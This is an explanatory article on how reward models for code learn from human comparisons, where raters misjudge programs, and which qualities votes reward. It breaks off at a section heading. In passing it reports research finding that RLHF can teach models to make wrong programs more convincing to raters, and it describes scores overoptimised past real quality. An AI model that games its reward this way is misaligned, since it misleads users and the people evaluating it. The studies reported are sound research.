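# Reward models for code trained on human preferences: what they learn and where they misjudge quality

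## How does a reward model learn to score code from human comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer to others. Developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) build reward models because training requires judging far more answers than any team of people could read. When the request is for code, the answer is a program, usually with some explanation.

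In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the code-writing model (the policy) is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Much of the later work follows the method in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper.

### One request, two programs

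Suppose someone asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the original order. A language model writes two answers:

```python
# Program A
def dedupe(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            result.append(item)
    return result

# Program B
def dedupe(items):
    return list(set(items))
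```

Program B is shorter but wrong, because a Python set does not keep the order of its items. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, Program A returns 3, 1, 2, while Program B returns 1, 2, 3. Both programs return 1, 2, 3 for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, so someone who tries only that example will not notice the error.

A rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This gives a preference pair, made up of the request and both answers, with one marked as preferred. Some datasets record more. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Most reward model training discards this extra detail and uses only which answer was preferred.

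### From a choice to a loss

Say the reward model, partway through training, gives Program A a score of 1.2 and Program B a score of 0.4. To learn from the rater's choice, the training procedure needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the loss from it. Each item has a hidden strength, which must be positive, and an item of strength p beats an item of strength q with probability p / (p + q). A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the derivation writes each strength as e raised to the score. With scores a and b for the two programs:

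P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives the second form. In the example, a − b is 0.8 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the result is 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts a 69% chance that a rater prefers A.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked Program B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss would have been 1.17. Minimising the average loss over all pairs is the same as finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

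Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The strength of the push on each score is one minus the predicted probability of the human's choice. In the example, this is 0.31, upward on A and downward on B. If one training step moved the scores to 1.3 and 0.3, the probability would rise to 0.73 and the loss would fall to 0.31.

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
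|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair barely changes the reward model if the model already agrees with the rater by a wide margin, and changes it most if the model disagrees. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A rater's mistake therefore changes the model a lot when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

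Raters can also rank more than two answers at a time. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because pairs from one request overlap heavily. They prevented this by processing all the pairs from a request together.

A bare choice between two responses doesn't show how strong the preference was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that a reward model trained the standard way learns strength only indirectly, through how it generalises between comparisons. If raters record strength, the loss can use it directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by one for "slightly better", two for "better" and three for "much better". Accuracy on RewardBench,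 a general test set for reward models, rose modestly, from 91.5% to 92.7%.

The label also leaves out the rater's reason. The rater may have picked Program A because it keeps the order or because its loop was easier to follow, and the label is the same in both cases. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, in place of the reason, the model learns whatever features recur among preferred answers. If most preferred answers are detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant.

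### Why a score means little on its own

The formula above depends only on the difference a − b. If Program A scores 101.2 and Program B scores 100.4, the probability is still 0.69 and the loss is still 0.37. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined, because adding any constant that depends only on the request produces an equally good reward model. So a score of 1.2 does not mean that a program is good, and a list function that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than a database query that scores 0.9.

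Developers can set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its own labelers averaged zero. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which would pull scores of 1.2 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and −0.4 while keeping the difference between them the same. This makes it safe to combine several reward models, which was the penalty's purpose. It does not make scores comparable across requests, because it pulls the average of each pair towards zero whether both programs are excellent or terrible.

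In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much these offsets matter for general requests rather than code. They took 378 requests with four human-rated answers each, scored the answers with six reward models, and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. Then, from each score, they subtracted the same model's average score for other answers to that request. This does not change the ranking within any request, so it cannot change pairwise accuracy (the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher). But it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

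That result is a little surprising, because removing the offsets should have helped if they were pure noise. The raw scores did carry some information about which requests had received better answers, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not train for this. But that information is not reliable across datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers on one half of the data kept 46% to 60% on a different dataset.

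Developers can give the scores a common scale by training on absolute ratings, either instead of choices or alongside them. In a matched experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a small reward model that also learned each request's average rating selected better answers across requests than one that learned only the differences, although its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Raters could also compare answers to different requests, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes the theory allows, but it seems strange to ask someone whether a sorting function is better than an unrelated web page.

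### Scalar, pairwise and generative reward models

The standard reward model, called a scalar reward model, is a modified language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a long list of numbers at each token, and passes the last list through an output layer that gives probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that turns the last list into a single score. The model takes in the request and the program as one text and never runs the program, so anything it has learned about how code behaves, such as Python sets not preserving order, comes from text.

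Scalar models train on pairs but score answers one at a time, so ranking ten programs takes ten passes through the model. A pairwise model takes two answers together and outputs which is better. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a pairwise model for code, CodeFavor, in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. It takes the request, two programs and a criterion such as security, and outputs a single token, "A" or "B". A pairwise model can learn to favour whichever program comes first, so they trained CodeFavor on every pair in both orders.

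A reward model that compares answers in pairs needs 45 comparisons to cover every pair among ten answers, as *RewardAnything* (2025) calculates, and reinforcement learning may need this for every request. Its verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen with scalar scores. A common compromise is to use each type of model where it fits. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained its chat system's policy on scalar scores and used a pairwise model as a second opinion during evaluation.

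A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score or naming a winner. An LLM judge works similarly, but it is a general language model given a prompt and no special training for the task. People can check the written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues estimate in HelpSteer3-Preference that each verdict takes more than 100 times as much computation as one from a scalar model.

It is unclear whether writing critiques makes reward models more accurate. HelpSteer2-Preference trained models to imitate the raters' written justifications, and these reached 88.1% on RewardBench, below the 92.7% of the best scalar model trained from scratch on the same comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference trained the critiques with reinforcement learning and got the opposite result. Its best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, against 82.4% for its best scalar model.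 But it had also switched to a base model already trained to reason at length, after its first choice failed, so the base model may explain some or all of the gain.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 reward models on code and found the scalar ones clearly stronger at scoring a single program without a reference solution. It attributes the gap to the coarseness of scores written as text. *Poolwise* provides some support for this. Two Claude models rated each answer ten times with a single digit, and even after the ten ratings were averaged, 27% of pairs were tied for one model and 36% for the other.

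### What developers do with the score

The first use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a program, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring programs become more likely. Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

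For example, if Program A scores 1.2, the policy is now about 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, and β is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and the reward is about 0.9. The penalty is there because the raters compared only certain kinds of answers. A policy that drifts far enough will write programs unlike any of them, and the score for such a program is little more than a guess. OpenAI added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Request-specific offsets do no harm here, because the policy does not choose the request and adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change which answer is best.

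Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 against a reward model built on HelpSteer3-Preference data. Its score on the coding part of WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0.

The second use is best-of-n, which doesn't change any weights. The policy writes n programs for the same request, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires n times as much generation, and the result can't be better than the best of the n programs. With n = 32, *ACECODER* (2025) reports an average gain of about 10 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5 for a coding model of similar size.

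Unlike essays and chat, code can also be scored by running it. A test-based reward runs the program on prepared inputs and gives credit if the outputs are right. A test with the list 3, 1, 3, 2 would reject Program B without any rater or learned score. Paul and colleagues describe this kind of reward as the dominant one in training models to write code. But it is only as reliable as its test cases, since both programs would pass a test with 1, 2, 2, 3, and it needs code that runs on its own. Developers sometimes combine the two approaches. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had test results for its training problems but considered the test coverage too limited, so for *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) it trained a reward model on those results and used the learned score instead.

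### What is good, what a rater picks, and what the model predicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward for a program could be whether it is correct. The human reward is what a person with limited time judges it to be. The proxy reward is an inexpensive automatic signal that replaces the person's judgment during training, and a reward model's learned score is one example. The score can therefore differ from the program's quality in two ways, because the score may not match the person's judgment and that judgment may itself be wrong.

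Wen and colleagues measured how far human judgments of code can differ from its actual correctness. Their raters were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. In a pilot, the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model, so they used a cruder proxy, treating a program as approved if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this proxy, nearly as high as their 0.63 correlation with each other, but at only 0.49 with actual correctness.

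In the list function example, a hurried rater tries 1, 2, 2, 3, sees that both programs give the right output, and picks Program B because it is one line long. The dataset now contains a preference pair that ranks the wrong program higher. A reward model that learned this pair perfectly would score B above A and have 100% pairwise accuracy on it, because pairwise accuracy measures whether the model agrees with the rater, not whether the rater was right.

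### Labels that do not come from raters

The Bradley–Terry loss works on any pair with a marked winner, and for code, the winner is often not chosen by a person. *ACECODER* marks as the winner the program that passes more machine-written tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) takes its pairs from problems with verified solutions. Liu and colleagues paired code from before and after a programmer's commit (a saved change to a project), and also paired a weaker language model's code with a stronger model's revision of it. Paul and colleagues trained their reward models on more than 350,000 pairs drawn from commits, programming-contest submissions and programs with deliberately inserted bugs. In this group, only HelpSteer3-Preference uses direct human judgments, with 8,857 code comparisons by people with software engineering experience.

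Code reward models do not all learn the same thing. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were told to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, in addition to the usual guidelines. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on those code comparisons alone, it scored 65.5% on the code section of RM-Bench and 54.8% on the coding section of JudgeBench, another test set, where guessing gives 50%. Only correctness counts in both sections. Yet the same model had the highest score of any they trained, 94.0%, on the part of RM-Bench where the right answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one. Their explanation is that the model had learned what its annotators were asked to look for, while the two coding tests measured something else.

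## How are human comparisons of code collected, and how often are they right?

Some of the first human preference data about code came from votes that people had already cast for another purpose. Among the early specialised collections, Wang and colleagues list a dataset from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Visitors vote answers up or down, so two answers to the same question with different totals make a preference pair. These votes are plentiful and easy to collect, but nobody asked the voters to compare the two answers or even read both, and an older answer has had longer to collect votes. For newer datasets, people see two answers from language models side by side and choose between them.

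HelpSteer3-Preference and the public voting site BigCodeArena both collect human comparisons of code, but they differ in who votes, what instructions the voters get, and whether the voters see the programs run.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: hired raters with written rules

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia took the coding prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023, and sampled them by programming language. The code samples cover 14 language groups. Python makes up 38.2%, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which often occur together and count as one group, make up 23.3%. No other language makes up more than 6%.

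Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each request. The pool dates from August 2024 and ranges from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, so in some pairs one model was probably much stronger than the other. If a request came in the middle of a conversation, models from the pool also rewrote the assistant's earlier turns, because Nvidia wanted to avoid text generated by ChatGPT.

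The data company Scale AI recruited the raters. About a quarter of them were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. Each rater worked through the same steps:

1. Flag and skip unsuitable tasks, such as a request that depends on a file missing from the conversation.
2. Rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness.
3. Pick a point on the six-step preference scale, or a seventh option, that neither answer is valid. There is no option for a tie.
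4. Justify the choice briefly.

Under the guidelines, raters should base their preference first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. Length and complexity should normally matter only if the answers are otherwise equal, in which case raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. For code, raters also checked whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style.

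The definitions of the options are a bit odd for code. "Much better" covers pairs in which one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also pairs with major differences in readability and formatting, so a broken program and a hard-to-read one can get the same rating.

Raters could search the web to check facts but not use AI tools. The published guidelines contain no instruction to run the code. A rater could follow them and judge the two list functions from the earlier example by reading alone, but would then need to know that Python sets don't preserve order.

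### Why the reported agreement is so high

Wang and colleagues recorded three to five ratings of each sample on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They removed any sample that at least one rater had called invalid. For each remaining sample, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, and they removed the sample if those three differed by more than two points. The final label was the rounded average of the three. Samples that averaged out to zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used in reward model training.

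For the code samples, they report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.897. Kappa measures how much better people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version used here squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

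The cleaning produces some of the agreement behind the 0.897 figure, so the figure overstates how much experienced programmers agree about code. Suppose five people compare the two list functions. Three try only the list 1, 2, 2, 3, see the same output from both programs, and prefer the one-line Program B, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2. The other two try 3, 1, 3, 2, notice that Program B loses the order, and both rate the pair −3. The average of all five ratings is −0.2, which very slightly favours the correct program.

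The cleaning step keeps 1, 2 and 2, the three closest ratings. Their average rounds to 2, so the wrong program is labeled "better". The average squared distance between ratings falls from 13.4 to 0.67, so in the cleaned data three software engineers appear to agree almost perfectly.

In most cases, a rater who disagrees with the others was probably careless, and dropping that rating is sensible. But when the code has a subtle bug, that rater may be the only one who found it. If only three people rate a pair and one finds the bug, the whole pair is likely to be dropped, which leaves fewer hard cases in the dataset.

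By a rough calculation, the filter guarantees a good part of the 0.897 kappa. Three ratings that span at most two points have an average squared distance of at most 8/3, or about 2.7, which happens if two are at one end and one is at the other. The final code labels have a standard deviation of 1.92, so two labels picked at random have an average squared distance of about 2 × 1.92², or 7.4. Kappa would then be 1 − 2.7/7.4, or about 0.64, even if the raters disagreed as much as the filter allows on every remaining sample. The exact floor could be different, because this calculation treats the spread of the averaged labels as the spread of the individual ratings and takes distances straight from the −3 to 3 scale. Wang and colleagues credit the filter for the high kappa, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

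Liu and colleagues, who built the CodeFavor model, found less agreement in a smaller collection. They took 309 coding tasks, picked two programs for each, and asked three developers per pair which one they would use, with the option to skip ties. Only 145 pairs had no conflicting preferences. Both programs in each pair came from the same language model, so they were probably closer in quality than the pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Still, the result suggests that raw opinions about code agree much less than a kappa near 0.9 implies.

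### BigCodeArena: users who run both programs

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BIGCODEARENA* that people often misjudge code they haven't run, so their site runs both programs being compared. In their example, two models were asked for a photo gallery website. Both wrote code that looked reasonable, and it was hard to tell from the source which was better. When the programs ran, one produced a working grid of images and the other's result was worse.

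BigCodeArena extends Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A user types a request, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site extracts the code, installs any libraries it needs, and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a faulty program can't do damage). It shows the answers only after both programs have finished, so that users don't favour a model just for being faster. The user can click through the resulting web page or game, edit the code and run it again. The user then votes for one of the models, a tie, or "both bad", and the site reveals the models' names.

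Starting in February 2025, the site offered ten models and collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses over five months. Zhuo and colleagues advertised it in open-source communities and did not pay participants. They also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them detailed guidelines, and required conversations of at least two exchanges. After removing conversations that were too short or in which no code ran, they had 4,731 usable votes, about a third of the total.

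Most of the requests are for programs that people can look at. Web design accounts for 36.1% of requests and games for 16.0%, while problem solving, which includes algorithms, accounts for 22.8%. The site also instructed the models to write self-contained programs in a single file, so the votes provide little evidence about changes to one module of a large existing system.

Users can also run a program without testing it thoroughly. The site recorded what users did with web pages and games, and 72.0% of the 5,557 sessions in the analysis lasted 30 seconds or less. Only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In half a minute, a user can see that a page is blank or that a button does nothing, but won't find out that a booking form accepts past dates unless they happen to try one.

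To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of the comparisons to two experts with more than five years of programming experience. The experts did not see the original votes, had to run every program, and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

The experts agreed with the site's users about as often as they agreed with each other. Even after running the code, two experts chose different options in roughly one comparison in six, though some of those splits may be one expert picking a winner and the other calling a tie. The kappas between the experts and the original votes were 0.61 and 0.72. These are well below Nvidia's 0.897, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because this study used different answer options and had no step that discarded disagreements.

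Execution results help automatic judges too. Most of the language models that Zhuo and colleagues tested predicted these votes better when shown the programs' output.

### How often developers pick the better program

Agreement between people doesn't show that they are right. For that, someone needs pairs with a known answer, and Liu and colleagues built a set of them, called CodePrefBench. It contains three groups of pairs with an answer that doesn't depend on opinion:

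- 660 pairs for correctness, each with a human-written solution and a language model's solution that fails the tests.
- 352 pairs for efficiency, in which both programs are correct but one executes fewer processor instructions.
- 207 pairs for security, each with a program that a static analyser (a tool that looks for known dangerous patterns without running the code) had flagged, and a repaired version that passed the same analyser.

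Eighteen software developers compared pairs of code samples. Three developers rated each pair, and the majority vote decided. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. The majority votes were 84.9% accurate on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security.

The security score is 59.7%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give, because the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure and the scoring gives half a point for a tie. Those ties contribute 37.0 points to the score, and the other 22.7 come from pairs in which the developers picked the secure program. They picked the vulnerable one in only 3.4% of pairs, so when they did see a difference, they were right 87% of the time (22.7/26.1).

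The published margins allow the same sum for the other two groups:

| Quality | Chose the better program | Chose the worse program | Tie | Published score | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 3.4% | 73.9% | 59.7% | 87% |

This changes the ranking, making efficiency the developers' worst area. They picked the slower program in a fifth of all pairs and rarely said they saw no difference. On security, they mostly noticed no difference. The 87% is also based on only about 54 pairs, so it could easily be several points off.

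The 87% figure applies if developers discard ties, which leaves them with a small set of fairly reliable security labels. But raters in a general preference dataset usually aren't asked about security. If they see no security difference, they choose for some other reason, such as a clearer layout, and that reason will favour the secure program only about half the time. Even 59.7% may be too high for ordinary preference data, because Liu's developers knew they were meant to look for vulnerabilities.

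Mistral Large 2, a general language model from 2024, picked the secure version in 99.5% of the same pairs, so the vulnerabilities were not deeply hidden. An automatic analyser can recognise these kinds of flaws, and so can a model trained on a lot of text about security, but a generalist programmer may not know the patterns.

The developers also didn't seem to know when they couldn't judge the code well. They didn't report low confidence for any rating in any group. For efficiency, they reported "high" confidence in 88.7% of ratings and "very high" in 11.3%. They reported "very high" confidence more often for correctness (31.8%), which they could check by running a few tests by hand, so their confidence carried some information. But filtering out low-confidence ratings would not have removed the errors on efficiency.

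The 84.9% accuracy on correctness was also measured under fairly good conditions. The tasks were short, self-contained functions, one program in each pair was definitely right and the other definitely wrong, and the developers judged only one quality. Their judgments were also combined by majority vote, whereas each BigCodeArena vote comes from one person. If three people made mistakes independently and never called a tie, each would need to be right only about 75% of the time for the majority to be right 85% of the time. Real raters tend to miss the same bugs, so a single developer's accuracy is probably between 75% and 85%.

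Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, and about 9 minutes when judging efficiency or security. With three developers per pair, that is 23.4 minutes of labour, which Liu and colleagues price at about $6.1 using California's minimum wage. Experienced programmers would cost several times more. At the same pace, three ratings for each of the 8,857 code samples in HelpSteer3-Preference would take about 3,450 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

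### What OpenAI's reviewers missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested contractors from the pool whose judgments were used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to write each review, so the process was far more careful than a normal preference rating.

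The researchers needed programs with known bugs, so they paid contractors to put subtle ones into answers that ChatGPT had written. One answer had a function that created a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced its body with `[[]] * n`, a Python expression that looks equivalent but repeats the same inner list n times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

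Other contractors reviewed the altered programs, as did two language models: ChatGPT, with a suitable prompt, and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques of code. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the people did, although the paper plots the catch rates without giving the numbers. If anything, the test favored the human reviewers, because the contractors who inserted the bugs were told to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Training on similar bugs gave CriticGPT some advantage, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the human reviewers.

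McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the gap, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the Python library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason makes the result a little less damning, because a reviewer who lists eight possible problems is more likely to mention the real one than one who lists two. The models were also much more likely to list problems that were trivial or didn't exist.

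It's harder to say how many natural bugs people miss. The study included a set of real ChatGPT mistakes, but it drew them from answers in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so the set can't show how often people miss such bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on this set, but that figure isn't a miss rate either.

Answers that a first rater had called "flawless" provide better evidence. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of these, and when it claimed to find a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another contractor. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the numbers don't transfer directly.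 But they suggest that a second person checking without a critique would have missed many of the same problems as the first.

### What AI help changed

In the main experiments, some contractors started from a draft critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or add to. Other contractors preferred the resulting reviews to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. The assisted reviews covered more of the serious problems than the unassisted ones and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They did not cover more problems than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mostly by deleting false alarms.

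OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that the model had invented. It also notes that rating gets harder as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, because its remaining mistakes are more subtle. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can itself make wrong programs more convincing to raters.

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to preference labelling. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, and the AI critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that a single critique could not match the computation they had used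 to generate many attempts at each problem and find one that passed.

That part of the result may well be out of date, because the critic was an early version, as large as GPT-4, and current models are far better at contest problems. The decline in human accuracy is less likely to have gone away, because the contractors' 20-minute limit doesn't increase as models improve.

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT's approach. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that can read a whole repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a request and a short answer. In tests on open-source projects, this access helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

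These newer figures mostly describe the AI reviewer, with people responding to its comments. When the reviewer commented on a person's change, the author altered the code 53% of the time, compared with 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Neither number measures accuracy, because an ignored comment may be wrong, trivial, or correct but inconvenient.

Like the contractors, AI reviewers can lack domain knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a very small test with one bug planted in each of five Python functions. Claude found all five in every run when the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years. For a second set of bugs, which required knowledge of what the program was for, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. The reviewers in that second test had no specification. Human raters often lack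 one too, and have only a short request and no way to ask the user what it meant.

Trębacz and colleagues also compared how well their reviewer recovered known bugs in human-written and AI-written code. It consistently found more of them in the human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster when it had less computation. But the test used only issues that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many bugs every human reviewer had overlooked.

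## Which qualities of code do human preferences reward?

A preference pair shows which program raters preferred but not why, and a reward model learns from whatever mix of reasons they applied. Knowing that mix makes it easier to judge how well a model reproduces it.

### The reasons raters give

Wang and colleagues looked for reasons in the short justifications that the HelpSteer3-Preference raters wrote. They grouped common words from such justifications under five qualities, then counted how many justifications contained at least one word for each.

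| Quality | Some of its keywords | Code | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | correct, incomplete, error, missing | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | clear, confusing, redundant, structure | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Verbosity | concise, short, detailed, thorough | 38.0% | 31.3% |
| Helpfulness | helpful, useful, instruction | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| Complexity | simple, easy, difficult, basic | 12.5% | 8.6% |

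The code column adds up to 179% because a justification can mention several qualities. Clarity came up almost as often as correctness, even though the guidelines ranked correctness higher. The raters may still have followed the guidelines, because when both programs work, or both appear to, raters have to choose between them on some other quality.

The counts are rough. Wang and colleagues call the method high-precision and low-recall, meaning that a keyword usually indicates the right quality but many reasons contain no keyword. For code, even the precision is doubtful. The word "list" counts towards coherence because it normally refers to formatting, but a rater discussing a Python program may mean the data type. "Understand" counts towards correctness, although "easy to understand" is a comment about readability. The counts also don't show whether raters wanted more or less of a quality,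 since "concise" and "detailed" both fall under verbosity.

Some of these reasons probably come from the guidelines. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra mentions of verbosity in code to the instruction to check for sufficient comments, and the extra mentions of complexity to the instruction about coding style. Different guidelines would likely lead to different reasons.

People are also not very good at explaining their own choices, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a tool to find the reasons in the preference data. It converts both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), subtracts one from the other, and trains a small neural network to break the difference into a few features that a person can name, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance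 of winning. On the voting site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length.

That figure excludes coding requests. Movva and colleagues filtered coding and maths questions out of all seven of their datasets, because correctness may dominate those choices and text embeddings probably don't capture it. So the tool has not shown which features win votes for code. The evidence on code comes from studies that picked a quality in advance and tested it.

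### Correctness

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship between how many tests a model passes and how many votes it wins, though the two should rise together if people mainly rewarded correct code. They built an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, that suggests two completions from different language models as a developer works. The developer presses Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to reject both. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, the extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models.

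Chi and colleagues then compared their ranking of the models with other rankings, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The correlations with three benchmarks that score objectively checkable answers (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's vote-based rankings was 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding requests.

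Ten models are too few for these correlations to be strong evidence that people want something other than working code. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.7 to 0.6 for the correlation of −0.10 and about 0 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62. Some of the benchmarks had scores for only eight or nine of the models.

The ten models were also hard to tell apart. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and the scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.07. By the formula from the first section, the best model would beat the worst only about 55% of the time. This is partly because users accepted the completion shown on top in 86% of votes. The extension randomised the order, so this didn't favour any model, but it pushed every win rate towards 50%.

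The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, enough time to read a few lines but not to test them. Users favoured longer completions. One unit of the study's normalised length difference shifted the odds of a completion being chosen about as much as swapping the worst model for the best.

The type of task affected the win rates between models more than the programming language did. Chi and colleagues split the votes in several ways and counted how many of 90 possible changes in win rates were large. Comparing web front-end and back-end work with algorithm problems produced 28 large changes, while comparing Python with all other languages produced only 6. Algorithm problems made up 18% of the requests, although many benchmarks consist mostly of them. So a model can top a benchmark and still disappoint developers who care a lot about correctness, because it is worse at the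 work they do.

*CodeArena* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 397 requests chosen to reflect real use, and it also reports results that differ from those of benchmarks that run the code. Neither study asked raters to choose between a correct program and a wrong one. When Liu and colleagues did, developers usually picked the correct program, so people do reward correctness when they can see it. The weak correlations mostly show that benchmark rankings poorly predict which models win quick votes on everyday work.

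### Readability and comments

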